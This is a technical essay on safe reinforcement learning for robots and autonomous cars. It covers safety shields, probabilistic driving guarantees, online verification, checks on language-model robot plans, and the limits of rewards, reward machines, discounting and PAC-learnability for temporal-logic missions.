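While the car drives, a program translates its observations into a state of the model and looks up which actions are within the limit. If no action is, the shield chooses the least risky one. The engineer can also add an opponent to the model, as in reactive synthesis, and compute the risk assuming the opponent does the worst it can.

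A shield of this kind enforces a mission's prohibitions but does not make the robot complete its tasks. If the mission is to patrol rooms A and B and stay out of room C, the shield blocks moves into room C. It does not stop the robot from waiting in the hall indefinitely, because at every step the robot could still resume its patrol. The reward must therefore give the robot an incentive to patrol.

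Pranger and Könighofer's tool, TempestPy, computes shields and connects them to standard training software. They tested it in small grid worlds, with five training runs for each setting. In one grid world, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava. An unshielded planner learned to reach the goal reasonably well but fell into the lava throughout training. Shielded planners with risk limits of 1 and 0.1 per cent fell in only a few times and earned high rewards early on. The shield's model was accurate because the software generated it from the grid world. The tool has to list every state of the model, which limits it to small state spaces.

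### Masking, replacement and projection

A shield can restrict the planner's choices or replace its unsafe ones. Suppose a car's planner would accelerate at 1.5 m/s², but the check shows that only values from −4 to 0.6 are safe. Masking limits the planner to this range before it chooses. Replacement lets the planner choose any action and substitutes some safe action if the choice is unsafe, perhaps braking at −4. Projection substitutes the closest safe action, here 0.6.

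Masking requires the whole set of safe actions and a learning algorithm that can be restricted to that set. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) states that replacement and projection often require less computation, because the shield has to find only one safe action. Replacement also works with any learning algorithm, but it can distort what the planner learns. If the planner chooses to accelerate and the shield brakes instead, the training data may record the result of braking as the result of accelerating.

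Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods in a 2023 benchmark, and Jin and colleagues report that replacement performed best. The test tasks were balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor drone, so the ranking may not carry over to traffic.

### A left turn past a car and a pedestrian

One of the early driving experiments masked actions according to an LTL specification. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, simulated a left turn at a junction without traffic lights. The planner chose among hard braking, moderate braking, constant speed and acceleration. The specification was

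¬collision U goal

with a required probability of 0.9999. Before training, the researchers divided positions and speeds into a grid and computed the best achievable probability of meeting the formula after each action. The planner could then choose only actions that kept this probability above 0.9999, both in training and afterwards. If there were none, it took the safest action available.

They ran 10,000 simulations of each planner. The rule-based driver in the comparison followed handwritten rules similar to those of the simulated traffic.

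| Planner | Pedestrian only | Car only | Car and pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0.05% collisions, 41.8 steps | 2.18%, 26.6 steps | 3.62%, 42.1 steps |
| Reward only | 0.63%, 22.7 steps | 0.20%, 14.8 steps | 0.96%, 22.2 steps |
| Reward with masking | 0%, 17.2 steps | 0%, 22.4 steps | 0%, 28.5 steps |
| Random choice with masking | 0%, 77.1 steps | 0%, 76.3 steps | 0%, 87.3 steps |

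The masked planner was both safer and faster than the rule-based driver in every scenario. When another car was present, it was slower than the planner trained on reward alone, and in the car-only scenario it was 52 per cent slower. The researchers tried to make the reward-only planner safe by raising the collision penalty. A penalty of 1.5 points gave the best safety at an acceptable speed, and with a penalty of 5 points the car never left its starting position.

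The rule-based driver was a weak baseline, since it collided on about one turn in 28 in the hardest scenario. The tests also do not establish the required probability, because with no collisions in 10,000 runs, the 95 per cent upper bound on the collision rate is about 0.03 per cent, three times the specified limit.

The model was also small, with 204 × 793 states, or about 162,000, when only the other car was present. Adding the pedestrian would have given 23 million. Bouton and colleagues therefore computed separately which actions were safe around the other car and which were safe around the pedestrian. The planner could use only actions that were safe around both, with hard braking as the fallback. This worked in the simulations, but checking each road user separately does not prove that the self-driving car can avoid both at once.

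### Why small risks add up

The probability guarantee also has a gap. The check evaluates each action assuming that the car will behave as safely as possible afterwards. But at the next step the planner can take another slightly risky action, which the check will also allow.

Suppose a robot can cross each wet patch either slowly, with no risk, or quickly, with a 1 per cent risk of sliding into a forbidden room. The mission has a risk limit of 1 per cent. At each patch, crossing quickly exactly meets the limit if the robot crosses every later patch slowly, so the shield allows it. The shield would therefore allow the robot to cross ten patches quickly, which carries a 9.6 per cent chance of failure.

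The same can happen with Bouton and colleagues' method. Each step can add nearly 0.01 percentage points of risk, so the total could reach about 0.2 per cent over the 22 steps of an average turn past another car. In the simulations, both the learned planner and one that picked allowed actions at random had collision rates far below that. For this junction, the simulations support a lower collision rate than the argument behind the shield does.

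When the permitted risk is zero, a shield can prevent every violation and never interfere with a planner that is already safe. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can always do both when the permitted risk is between zero and one.

To see why, suppose that a robot goes to the east or the west wing of a building with equal probability, that the shortcut in each wing has a 2 per cent risk, and that the limit for the mission is 1 per cent. A planner that takes the shortcut in only one wing, whichever it is, has a total risk of exactly 1 per cent, while a planner that takes it in both has a risk of 2 per cent. When the robot is in the east wing, the shield has no information about what the planner would have done in the west. If the shield allows both shortcuts, it permits an unsafe planner, and if it blocks the shortcut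 in either wing, it interferes with a safe one.

An optimistic shield assumes the planner would have been as safe as possible wherever the robot did not go. It never blocks a safe planner but can let an unsafe one through. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst, so it always keeps within the limit. In Heck and colleagues' experiments, however, it allowed no more actions than a zero-risk shield.

Heck and colleagues decide in advance where the planner may take the permitted risk. Their algorithm starts with a zero-risk shield and a record of the planner's choices. It adds these choices to the permitted ones, one at a time, as long as even the worst planner the shield would then allow stays within the risk limit. In the building, the shield might permit the shortcut in the east wing but not the one in the west. The algorithm can also learn during use, but it must wait until a trip ends to update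 the shield, because updating mid-trip could let unsafe planners through.

The table shows their results for a simulated delivery drone whose planner did not account for safety. The first figure is the probability of a crash and the second is the share of the planner's choices that the shield allowed. The "relative-risk" shield blocks an action if its risk exceeds that of the safest available action by too much.

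| Shield | Limit of 5% | Limit of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0%, all | 24.0%, all |
| Zero-risk | 0%, 21% | 0%, 21% |
| Relative-risk | 0.1%, 21% | 24.0%, all |
| Built during use | 4.9%, 25% | 16.0%, 54% |
| Built from records | 5.0%, 26% | 20.0%, 66% |

The relative-risk shield was almost useless here. At the stricter setting it allowed about as few choices as the zero-risk shield, and at the looser setting it blocked nothing and exceeded the limit. The new shields stayed within both limits, although they still blocked about three-quarters of the choices at 5 per cent. This model had only 1,859 states, while the largest in the study had about 87,000.

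A zero-risk shield also rules out mixtures such as taking the short delivery route on 21 per cent of trips. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) allows such mixtures by giving the planner a risk budget. If the delivery planner always picks the short route, which has a 2 per cent risk, and the budget is 0.5 per cent, the shield randomly switches 79 per cent of trips to the long route, bringing the average risk to 0.5 per cent.

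PROSH needs no model of the environment, because a neural network estimates the risks from experience. PROSH's guarantee depends on how accurate those estimates are. If the network estimated the risk of the short route at 1 per cent when it was actually 2 per cent, the shield would allow that route on 44 per cent of trips, and the true average risk would be about 0.94 per cent, nearly twice the budget.

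### Checking a plan while the car drives

A lookup table covering every state is impractical for a city street because there are too many possible traffic situations. The alternative is online verification, in which the car checks only its current plan in its current situation. Krasowski's work mainly uses reachability analysis for this.

Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s towards a crossing 18 metres ahead and makes a new plan every half second. A pedestrian standing 3 metres from the lane could walk at up to 2 m/s, so she could be in the lane in 1.5 seconds. The car would arrive in 1.8 seconds, so the system cannot approve a plan to drive straight through.

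It can still approve the next half second. The car will cover 5 metres, leaving 13. If it can brake at 5 m/s², it needs 10 metres to stop. The system therefore lets the car continue and stores a braking manoeuvre that begins half a second later. If the pedestrian has not moved by then, driving on for another half second would leave only 8 metres, too few to stop in, so the car carries out the stored manoeuvre and stops 3 metres before the crossing.

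The safety argument is that the car always has a stored manoeuvre that brings it safely to a stop. It starts with one, and it accepts a new plan only if that plan also ends in one. If the planner proposes something dangerous, or if the check takes too long, the car can still use the stored manoeuvre. The planner can therefore be an unverified neural network.

Christian Pek, Matthias Althoff and colleagues published a method of this kind for city traffic in 2020. It considers every movement that traffic rules allow other road users to make, and aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident. In recorded traffic situations, it kept the car safe even with a planner that did not account for other vehicles. The guarantee does not cover collisions caused by a road user who breaks the rules in a way the method does not consider.

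Krasowski applied online checks to cars and ships, and tested two of her general methods on hardware, where they ran in real time. Planners that trained with the checks usually learned at least as fast as those that received safety information only through the reward. She also warns that engineers must define safety tightly, because with a loose definition the only action the system can verify as safe at a city junction may be to stand still.

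### A shield learned from driving logs

Engineers can also put a shield around a planner that someone else has already trained. In *EvoPlan*, Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes images and text. About once a second, the model used the view from a car's front camera to choose whether to accelerate, coast, brake or make an emergency stop. They ran the tests on Bench2Drive, a set of driving tasks in the CARLA simulator.

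The researchers derived the shield's rules from recordings of human driving instead of writing them by hand. They created distorted versions of the recordings in which, for example, the car followed too closely or ran a red light. A search program then looked for an STL formula that the original recordings satisfied and the distorted versions violated. The resulting rules included stopping at red lights, keeping minimum distances and times to collision, and obeying speed limits that depended on the lane.

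The shield predicts the next five steps for each of the four commands. If the prediction for the model's chosen command violates the formula and a pedestrian or vehicle is close, the shield replaces that command with the one that has the highest robustness. A setting called α gives extra weight to commands that the original model ranks higher.

| Setting | Collisions | Red-light violations | Route completion | Routes completed | Vetoes |
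|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 14 | 13 | 69.2% | 32 | 0 |
| α = 0 | 4 | 3 | 67.2% | 30 | 7,784 |
| α = 0.05 | 5 | 6 | 67.3% | 30 | 7,807 |
| α = 0.10 | 5 | 6 | 67.6% | 31 | 8,047 |
| α = 0.20 | 9 | 5 | 67.9% | 31 | 7,041 |
| α = 0.30 | 4 | 4 | 67.8% | 31 | 8,552 |
| α = 0.50 | 9 | 7 | 67.6% | 31 | 10,157 |

Every shielded setting had fewer collisions and red-light violations than the unshielded driver, but completed one or two fewer routes. Chance could easily explain a fall from 14 collisions to 9, but is unlikely to explain a fall from 14 to 4. The number of collisions also goes up and down as α increases, so the table doesn't reliably show which setting is best.

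The remaining violations show that this shield offers a weaker guarantee than a shield computed from a complete model. It relies on a short prediction of what other road users will do. Because it intervenes only when someone is close, it may also let the car run a red light at an empty junction.

Nukapotula and colleagues have stronger evidence from simulated buildings with people walking around. They mined a second formula from recordings of people steering a robot by remote control, used it to shield two navigation policies, and tested each on 1,839 episodes. The share of episodes ending in a collision fell from 38.1 to 18.5 per cent for the first policy and from 30.1 to 5.2 per cent for the second. The share reaching the goal changed by about one percentage point or less for both.

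### Checking the trained network itself

Engineers can also try to prove that a trained neural network will always choose safe actions, in which case the car would need no shield while driving. Many networks consist of neurons that compute max(0, x), so each neuron is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes its input through unchanged. For any given combination of on and off neurons, the network is a set of linear equations, and a checker can search for an input that leads to a forbidden output.

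The number of cases makes checking difficult. Bouton and colleagues' network had three layers of 32 neurons. If all 96 were of this type, there would be up to 2⁹⁶ combinations, or about 8 × 10²⁸. Checkers can rule out most combinations without examining them one by one. Reluplex, an early tool from 2017, verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. Later tools can handle much larger networks, but mainly for narrow questions, such as whether small changes to one input could change the output.

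A driving requirement also depends on what the car and the traffic do next. Reachability analysis can deal with this by taking a set of starting situations, computing all the actions the network might choose and all the situations that could follow, and repeating the process. Each step usually overestimates the set of possible situations somewhat. After many steps, the computed set may include a collision that could never happen, and the proof then fails even though the planner is safe.

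A certificate avoids following the car step by step. For a car at distance d from a stop line and speed v, which can brake at 5 m/s², one possible certificate is

C = d − v²/10

C is the distance that would remain before the line if the car braked fully now. If C is at least zero at the start, and the network never chooses an action that makes it negative, the car can always stop before the line. The checker only has to prove that C stays at least zero over one step, but it must prove this for every possible situation. In traffic, someone must also find a formula that accounts for all other road users. Some researchers train a second network to provide the certificate along with the planner.

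Krasowski considers this kind of advance verification infeasible for many autonomous vehicles. Engineers would have to identify every possible traffic situation for a car, check the planner in all of them, and repeat the work after each update. Bouton and colleagues add that training has to start again if a check fails. According to Pranger and Könighofer, other researchers combine the two methods by verifying the network first and switching on the shield only in the regions where the network might be unsafe.

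### Robot plans written by language models

Language models can turn an instruction such as "put a clean cup on the table" into a list of actions, but the list may include steps that the robot cannot carry out. A logical check can catch these errors if engineers use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) to describe what must be true before each action and what changes afterwards. A program can go through the plan and stop at the first action whose conditions are not met. If there is no such action, it checks whether the end state meets the goal.

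In EvoPlan, a language model writes a plan, a checker called VAL examines it, and the model uses the error report to revise it. On one block-stacking puzzle, the first plan failed at its fourth action. The second had 16 actions that the robot could carry out, but they did not reach the goal. The third failed at its tenth action, and the fourth was valid, with eight actions.

Nukapotula and colleagues compared EvoPlan with other methods on 134 simulated household tasks. GPT-4o, an older language model, solved 21 per cent without a checker, while EvoPlan solved 98.5 per cent with a different model. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the check, because the models and the rest of the method also differed. A test on puzzles with misleading action names gives better evidence of which part of the method mattered. A simple loop that checked and repaired one plan at a time solved 88 per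 cent of these puzzles. EvoPlan's search, which keeps many candidate plans, solved 82 and 74 per cent with the same model, but its plans were shorter.

Fast Downward, a conventional planner, did as well or better with fewer resources when the goal and the action descriptions used the same vocabulary. When the household goals used different words, such as "heated" where the robot's description had "hot", it solved only 44 per cent. EvoPlan still solved 98.5 per cent, because the language model first translated the goal. But VAL cannot check whether that translation is right. If the model translated "heated" as "clean", VAL would accept a valid plan for washing the cup instead of heating it.

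A valid list of actions also doesn't ensure that the robot will avoid bumping into people, so EvoPlan checks the robot's path against the mined STL formula before each movement. In a simulated factory with 9 to 15 people walking around, the robot completed all five planned routes but had one collision, when a dense group left it no acceptable path. The researchers also ran a real robot in an office, using a simpler distance rule instead of the formula. It came within 0.975 metres of a person, slightly closer than its 1-metre limit allowed, but touched no one. When the robot needed a whole new plan, the language model took a median of 18 seconds to produce one, which is tolerable in an office but far too slow for a car in traffic.

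### What a shield costs

Critics say that shields make planners too cautious, and there is good evidence for this. In another of Heck and colleagues' models, a small grid with a pit, the planner's own failure rate was 12.5 per cent. When the permitted rate was 20 per cent, the planner needed no shield, but a zero-risk shield still blocked 98 per cent of its choices. On Bench2Drive, the strictest setting used 7,784 vetoes to prevent 20 collisions and red-light violations, or about 390 each. Some of those vetoes probably came from the same dangerous moments, but many must have been unnecessary.

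Interventions can also make the driving worse. Jin and colleagues explain that a shield acting only at the last moment can make a robot oscillate at the edge of the safe region or get stuck before it reaches its goal. They propose simulating several steps ahead, including the shield's own corrections, and choosing the safe action that leads to the best result. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* that switching between a learned planner and a different kind of controller commonly causes sudden, unstable movements.

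Nukapotula and colleagues found a further cause in one of their navigation policies, which keeps a memory of its recent actions. When the shield blocked a forward step, the policy's memory still recorded the step as taken. The policy then had to act in situations unlike any in its training, and its success rate fell by 4.3 percentage points. Giving some weight to the policy's preferences reduced the loss to 1.1 points.

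But how cautious a shielded planner is depends on its design. Bouton and colleagues' masked planner turned left faster than the rule-based driver, and when it had only one pedestrian to pass, it was also faster than the planner trained on reward alone. A shield can allow more actions if it predicts other road users' behaviour more accurately, or if the designers accept a small risk.

The objection that a shield enforces only what someone has specified is harder to answer. The rules that Nukapotula and colleagues mined for driving cover red lights, distances and speeds, but not school buses. The shielded car could pass a stopped school bus with its signals on, and the shield would not intervene as long as the car kept a safe distance and speed. The researchers acknowledge that their guarantees cover only the kinds of behaviour that their distorted examples and measured signals represent. A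 hand-written shield has the same limit, although engineers can read its rules and notice that none covers school buses.

A shield can also prevent collisions when the planner is poor, so a collision-free record with a shield is weak evidence that the planner drives well. In Bouton and colleagues' study, a planner that chose at random among the allowed actions had no collisions, like the trained planner, but took three to four and a half times as long. In the simulated buildings, adding a shield made the second navigation policy collide far less often, but it still reached its goal in only about a third of episodes.

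This matters most if the shield stops working, for example because a sensor fails. Bouton and colleagues note that their planner's value estimates are inaccurate in the dangerous states it never visited during training. In those states they rely on the safest precomputed action, but that action comes from the same calculation as the shield. Engineers can look for this weakness by recording how often the shield intervenes and testing the planner in simulation without the shield. They can also subtract a little reward for each intervention during training, so that the planner learns to need fewer.

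## Whether a reward can stand for a requirement

A shielded planner needs both a reward and a specification. Engineers could drop the specification if they could turn every mission requirement into a reward, but some tasks cannot be expressed by a reward that depends only on the present moment. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows this mathematically. It examines the reward hypothesis, an assumption held by many reinforcement learning researchers that pursuing any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal.

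### A corridor that no simple reward keeps clean

Abel and colleagues ask whether a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, can express a task. They consider three kinds of task. A designer may name a set of acceptable policies, in which case the reward must give them all the same return and every other policy a lower one. A designer may instead rank policies, for example as excellent, passable and forbidden, and leave some unranked. Or the designer may rank trajectories of a fixed length, for example by preferring those that reach the goal safely within 30 steps. Abel and colleagues prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

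Their smallest interesting example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies use each action in exactly one state. A cleaning robot that drives up and down a corridor has a task of this form. In each direction it can sweep the north side or the south side. To clean the whole floor, it must sweep one side on the way east and the other on the way west, and it doesn't matter which. If the robot starts by going east, a policy that sweeps side a eastwards and side b westwards has the return

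(R(east, a) + γR(west, b)) / (1 − γ²)

The returns of the two acceptable policies, north-then-south and south-then-north, add up to the sum of all four rewards, with two of them multiplied by γ. The returns of the two unacceptable policies, which sweep the same side every time, have the same sum. So no choice of rewards can give both acceptable policies higher returns than both unacceptable ones. The same problem arises for a robot on a grid that may pick any direction but must then keep to it.

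Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that takes a finite environment and a set of acceptable policies, decides whether a suitable reward exists, and finds one if so. It computes how often each acceptable policy visits each state, discounting later visits, and does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. A policy's return is the sum over states of its discounted visit frequency multiplied by the state's reward, so every condition on the returns is linear in the unknown rewards. A linear program then searches for rewards that give the acceptable policies equal returns, higher than their neighbours' by the largest possible margin. In the corridor that margin is zero, so no suitable reward exists.

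The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the designer has to know the environment, including its probabilities. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

Such tasks are not rare. The researchers drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

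The corridor result matters less in practice than it seems to, because an owner who wants a clean floor needs only one good planner. A reward for sweeping north on the way east and south on the way west produces one, but the engineer can write that reward only because the right way to sweep is already obvious.

The patrol mission is harder to express as a reward, because the right move from the hall depends on which room is due next. No reward based only on location and action can rule out every planner that fails the mission. At least one return-maximising planner will have no memory and always make the same move from the hall, so it will never visit one of the rooms. A planner that picks a room at random each time would complete the patrol, but if random choice earns the highest return, always picking room A earns it too.

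### Memory from the automaton

Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, use an even shorter mission, in which a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. They measure success by the average reward per step over an endless trip. A single visit doesn't change that average, so a car that stops once gets the same score as a car that never stops under every Markov reward.

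A reward machine, a small automaton that also assigns rewards, solves this. It has a finite set of states, a starting state, a rule for updating the state after each step, and a rule for the reward, which may depend on the machine's state. For the petrol station, three states are enough: no visits, one visit and more than one. The reward is 1 per step in the "one visit" state and 0 in the others. A car that visits exactly once therefore gets a long-run average reward of 1, and any other car gets 0.

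To train a planner with a reward machine, the engineer adds the machine's state to the planner's input. The reward is Markov again in this larger state space, so standard algorithms work without changes. The cleaning robot needs to store only which side it swept last, and it receives a reward of 1 whenever it sweeps the other. For the patrol, the four-state automaton already stores the needed history, so the engineer can give a reward each time the automaton reaches "round complete".

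Supporters of rewards can point out that a reward with enough memory does express the mission. Supporters of logic can answer that someone had to write down the order of events before anyone could attach numbers to it. I think both are right about the mathematics, but the second point matters more to an engineer's daily work, because the specification has to exist before a reward machine can replace it.

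### From a formula to a reward

Another problem with rewarding each completed round is that it favours speed. Suppose the robot can patrol rooms A and B through an inner passage, which takes four steps per round, or along an outer gallery, which takes eight. To enter the passage, it must cross a wet patch once, with a 10 per cent risk of sliding into room C. Over 800 steps, the passage yields 0.9 × 200 = 180 rounds on average and the gallery yields 100. The return-maximising planner therefore takes the passage, although the gallery satisfies the mission with certainty.

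A correct translation has to reward success, not how often it occurs. Researchers usually start by turning the formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. A Büchi automaton accepts a trace if it passes through accepting states infinitely often. A limit-deterministic one has an initial part, which may leave the choice of next state open, and a final part, which contains all the accepting states and never leaves that choice open. The automaton moves from the initial part to the final part by a jump that reads no label, which *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues, 2019) describes as a guess.

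The formula FG(dock), for example, requires the robot to eventually stay in its charging dock forever. The automaton stays in its initial part until the planner makes it jump. After the jump, every step in the dock is accepting, and a single step outside it means failure. The planner treats the jump as an extra action and can learn to make it only once the robot is able to stay in the dock. Guessing when to jump works here, unlike in a game against an opponent, because the planner both makes the guess and controls the robot. For a large fragment of LTL, these automata are only exponentially larger than the formula, whereas the deterministic automata in earlier work can be doubly exponential.

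Hasanbeig and colleagues reward the planner for reaching a set of accepting states, then give no further reward for that set until the planner has reached all the others. On the patrol, the robot receives a reward in room A, then in room B, then in room A again. They report a proof that the learned policy maximises the satisfaction probability in the limit. The result depends on how the rewards are combined, however, since a plain sum over a long run would still favour the wet passage.

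Le and colleagues avoid this by rewarding time instead of visits. Their machine selects one fixed routine that satisfies the formula, with a single action for each state, and gives a reward of 1 for each step the robot follows it. The rewards stop if the robot departs from the routine. Otherwise, the robot could sit in the hall and collect 1 per step, because it could still resume its patrol at any time. The average reward is now 0.9 for the passage and 1 for the gallery. Le and colleagues prove that no policy's average reward exceeds its satisfaction probability, and that the highest achievable values of the two are equal. A policy with the highest average reward therefore also has the highest satisfaction probability.

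If the engineer knows which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are, this machine is about as small as the automaton. Otherwise it must also store every transition it has seen, and it becomes exponentially large.

In *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) translate the formula into the task of reaching a target. Each accepting step has a small probability, say 1 in 1,000, of ending the run with a reward of 1. A robot that patrols forever eventually receives this reward, however slow its rounds are, so the passage again scores 0.9 and the gallery 1.

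With these odds, the reward arrives after 1,000 rounds on average. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020), Hahn, Perez and colleagues name this delay as the drawback of their translation, because learning then needs long episodes. They propose a reward that arrives earlier and show that it amounts to a discounted payoff with a biased discount. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also criticises several of the published reward functions as too inflexible to encourage exploration.

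A robot that is bound to fail can still win the lottery. If every crossing of the hall carries a 1 per cent risk of a slip, an endless patrol has no chance of success, but the robot wins the lottery before it slips about 4.7 per cent of the time. With a risk of 0.01 per cent per crossing, it wins about 83 per cent of the time. The safer robot gets the higher score, but neither score is the probability of satisfying the formula, which is zero for both robots. The best planner for the lottery is certain to be the best for the formula only if the chance of winning each draw is small enough. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) point out in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that how small it must be depends on the environment's unknown probabilities.

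### How the discount changes the best plan

Most planners train with an ordinary discount factor γ. Suppose a robot has two plans for reaching its dock. Plan A takes 10 steps and succeeds 95 per cent of the time, while plan B takes 40 steps and succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time. With a reward of 1 on success, their expected returns are 0.95γ¹⁰ and 0.999γ⁴⁰.

| Discount factor | Plan A | Plan B | Higher return |
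|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.859 | 0.668 | A |
| 0.998 | 0.931 | 0.922 | A |
| 0.999 | 0.941 | 0.960 | B |
| 0.9999 | 0.949 | 0.995 | B |

The two plans score equally when γ³⁰ = 0.95/0.999, which gives a discount factor of about 0.9983. Below that value, the planner chooses the plan that arrives 30 steps sooner but fails 50 times as often. Some owners might want that, but a requirement to reach the dock with the highest possible probability always favours plan B.

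No single discount factor works in every environment, because a reliable plan can always be slow enough to score lower than a quick, risky one. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, cite a 2022 proof by Rajeev Alur and colleagues that no translation of a goal-reaching task into discounted rewards preserves even near-optimal policies. In any one finite environment, a factor close enough to 1 works. But if the reliable plan took 1,000 steps longer and raised the success probability only from 99.8 to 99.9 per cent, the factor would have to exceed about 0.999999.

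A learner needs more samples as the discount factor γ approaches 1. According to the comparison in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025), the number needed for each state and action grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)³, so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9999 multiplies it by a million. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) adds that most algorithms also become less stable as γ approaches 1, and that over long horizons a neural network may be unable to distinguish the best action from the next best.

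Engineers can avoid the problem by not discounting. If the trip has a deadline, they can give a reward of 1 at the end for success and add up the rewards, so the expected return equals the probability of success. If the trip has no deadline but the robot stays in the dock once it arrives, they can give a reward of 1 for every step there and maximise the long-run average. Plan A then scores 0.95 and plan B 0.999, however long each takes.

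### Rewards built from robustness

All these translations give a planner no reward until it completes part of its mission, so early in training most attempts score equally badly. STL robustness is more informative, because a car that misses a required gap by 10 centimetres scores better than one that misses it by a metre.

Computing robustness also requires memory, because the current distance to another car does not show the worst margin so far. The engineer can add the worst margin so far to the state and use its change at each step as the reward. In the earlier example of a 2-metre gap, the margins were 4.1, 2.0, 0.7, 1.2 and 3.0 metres. The rewards are then 4.1, −2.1, −1.3, 0 and 0, which add up to the robustness of 0.7, but would not if they were discounted.

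Even with the right sum, the planner with the highest average robustness may not be the one most likely to keep the rule. Suppose the rule is to stay at least 2 metres from the other car. One planner's closest distance is 2.3 metres on every trip, for a robustness of 0.3. Another's is 3 metres on 95 per cent of trips and 1.5 metres on the rest. Its average robustness is much higher, at 0.95 × 1.0 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.925, but it breaks the rule on one trip in twenty, while the first never does.

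The designer can cap the score at zero, so that extra distance on good trips no longer makes up for violations. The careful planner then scores 0 and the other −0.025. But a capped score still combines how often a planner breaks the rule with how badly. A planner that breaks the rule by 10 centimetres on 10 per cent of trips gets −0.01, while one that breaks it by 1.9 metres on 1 per cent gets −0.019. The first planner scores higher despite having ten times as many violations. That may be the sensible choice, since the second planner's violations leave a gap of only 10 centimetres, which is nearly a crash, but it is a different objective from keeping the rule as often as possible. Yang and colleagues accordingly class a 2017 proposal for temporal-logic rewards among objectives that keep the temporal operators but change their meaning.

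### What a learner can know after finitely many trials

A correct translation determines which policy is best, but not how much experience a learner needs to find it. Researchers judge this by a standard called PAC ("probably approximately correct"). A learner meets the standard if, after a limited number of samples, it returns a policy within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. The number may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but it must be enough for every environment of that size.

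Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable exactly when there is a fixed number of steps after which one can always tell whether a trace satisfies it. This condition holds for "stay in the lane for the next two steps", but not for "eventually reach the dock", "never enter room C" or any requirement to patrol forever.

The proof uses two environments that look the same until a rare event occurs. For example, they could be two buildings, each with a robot in a lobby with two doors. One door leads to the robot's dock and the other to a stairwell it can't leave. The dock is behind the left door in one building and the right door in the other. Each time the robot tries a door, the door opens with probability p, and otherwise the robot stays in the lobby. A robot that knows which building it is in can succeed with certainty by trying the correct door until it opens.

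Until some door opens, the robot has no evidence about which building it is in. The probability that N attempts open nothing is (1 − p)ᴺ, and in that case no learner can do better than a coin toss in both buildings. To keep the probability of a bad policy below δ, it needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ at 10 per cent, that means 161 attempts if p is 0.01, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The learner does not know p, so no number of attempts fixed in advance is enough. Yang and colleagues show how to build such a pair of environments for any formula whose truth cannot be determined within a fixed number of steps. They also ran several published algorithms on environments of this kind, with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and found that the number of samples needed rose steeply as p fell.

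The difficulty with a prohibition is telling "never fails" from "fails very rarely". Suppose that one corridor is perfectly safe and another carries a one-in-a-million risk of failure per crossing. In 10,000 test crossings of the second corridor, the robot has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no failure. But an endless patrol succeeds with probability 1 in the safe corridor and 0 in the other, so a learner that confuses the two corridors misjudges the probability of success by the largest possible amount.

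Over a shift of 100 crossings, however, the success probabilities differ by only 0.01 percentage points, and few owners would care which corridor the robot used. The theorem is therefore strong evidence against learned guarantees that hold forever, but it has little bearing on a single shift or trip.

It doesn't favour rewards over logic either. Le and colleagues note that average rewards are not PAC-learnable, for the same reason. Discounted rewards are PAC-learnable because the distant future hardly affects them, so both the learner and the planner it produces can ignore a failure that is far enough off.

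### Finite missions and weaker meanings of "always"

The simplest response is to give the mission an end. If a fixed number of steps is enough to decide whether a formula holds, the engineer can add the automaton's state to the model, give a reward of 1 at the end if it does, and use a known algorithm with a PAC guarantee. For a patrol with a fixed shift, the planner must also keep track of the time, and at one decision per second an eight-hour shift has 28,800 steps. Plain LTL is clumsy for this because "a holds for 100 steps" takes 100 terms, so engineers use languages with built-in time limits. This approach guarantees nothing about what happens after the mission ends. A planner that has to keep the rules only until six o'clock may leave the robot stuck or with a flat battery soon afterwards.

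Another response is to change the logic. Geometric LTL, which Michael Littman and colleagues proposed in 2017, gives each temporal operator a random time limit. Suppose that "always" expires with probability 0.001 at each step and that the robot makes one crossing per step. The perfectly safe corridor then scores 100 per cent, the corridor with a one-in-a-million risk about 99.9 per cent, and one with a 1 per cent risk about 9 per cent. A learner that overlooks the tiny risk now loses almost nothing. But "always" now covers only about 1,000 steps on average, and has less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting beyond 5,000. Yang and colleagues leave open whether this logic is learnable. They conjecture that relaxed objectives such as the lottery are PAC-learnable once their settings are fixed.

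A learner can also return whatever guarantee it has reached. Yang and colleagues describe a 2019 algorithm that works within a time limit and reports a policy with an upper bound on the policy's error. The bound may be 100 per cent, in which case the result carries no guarantee.

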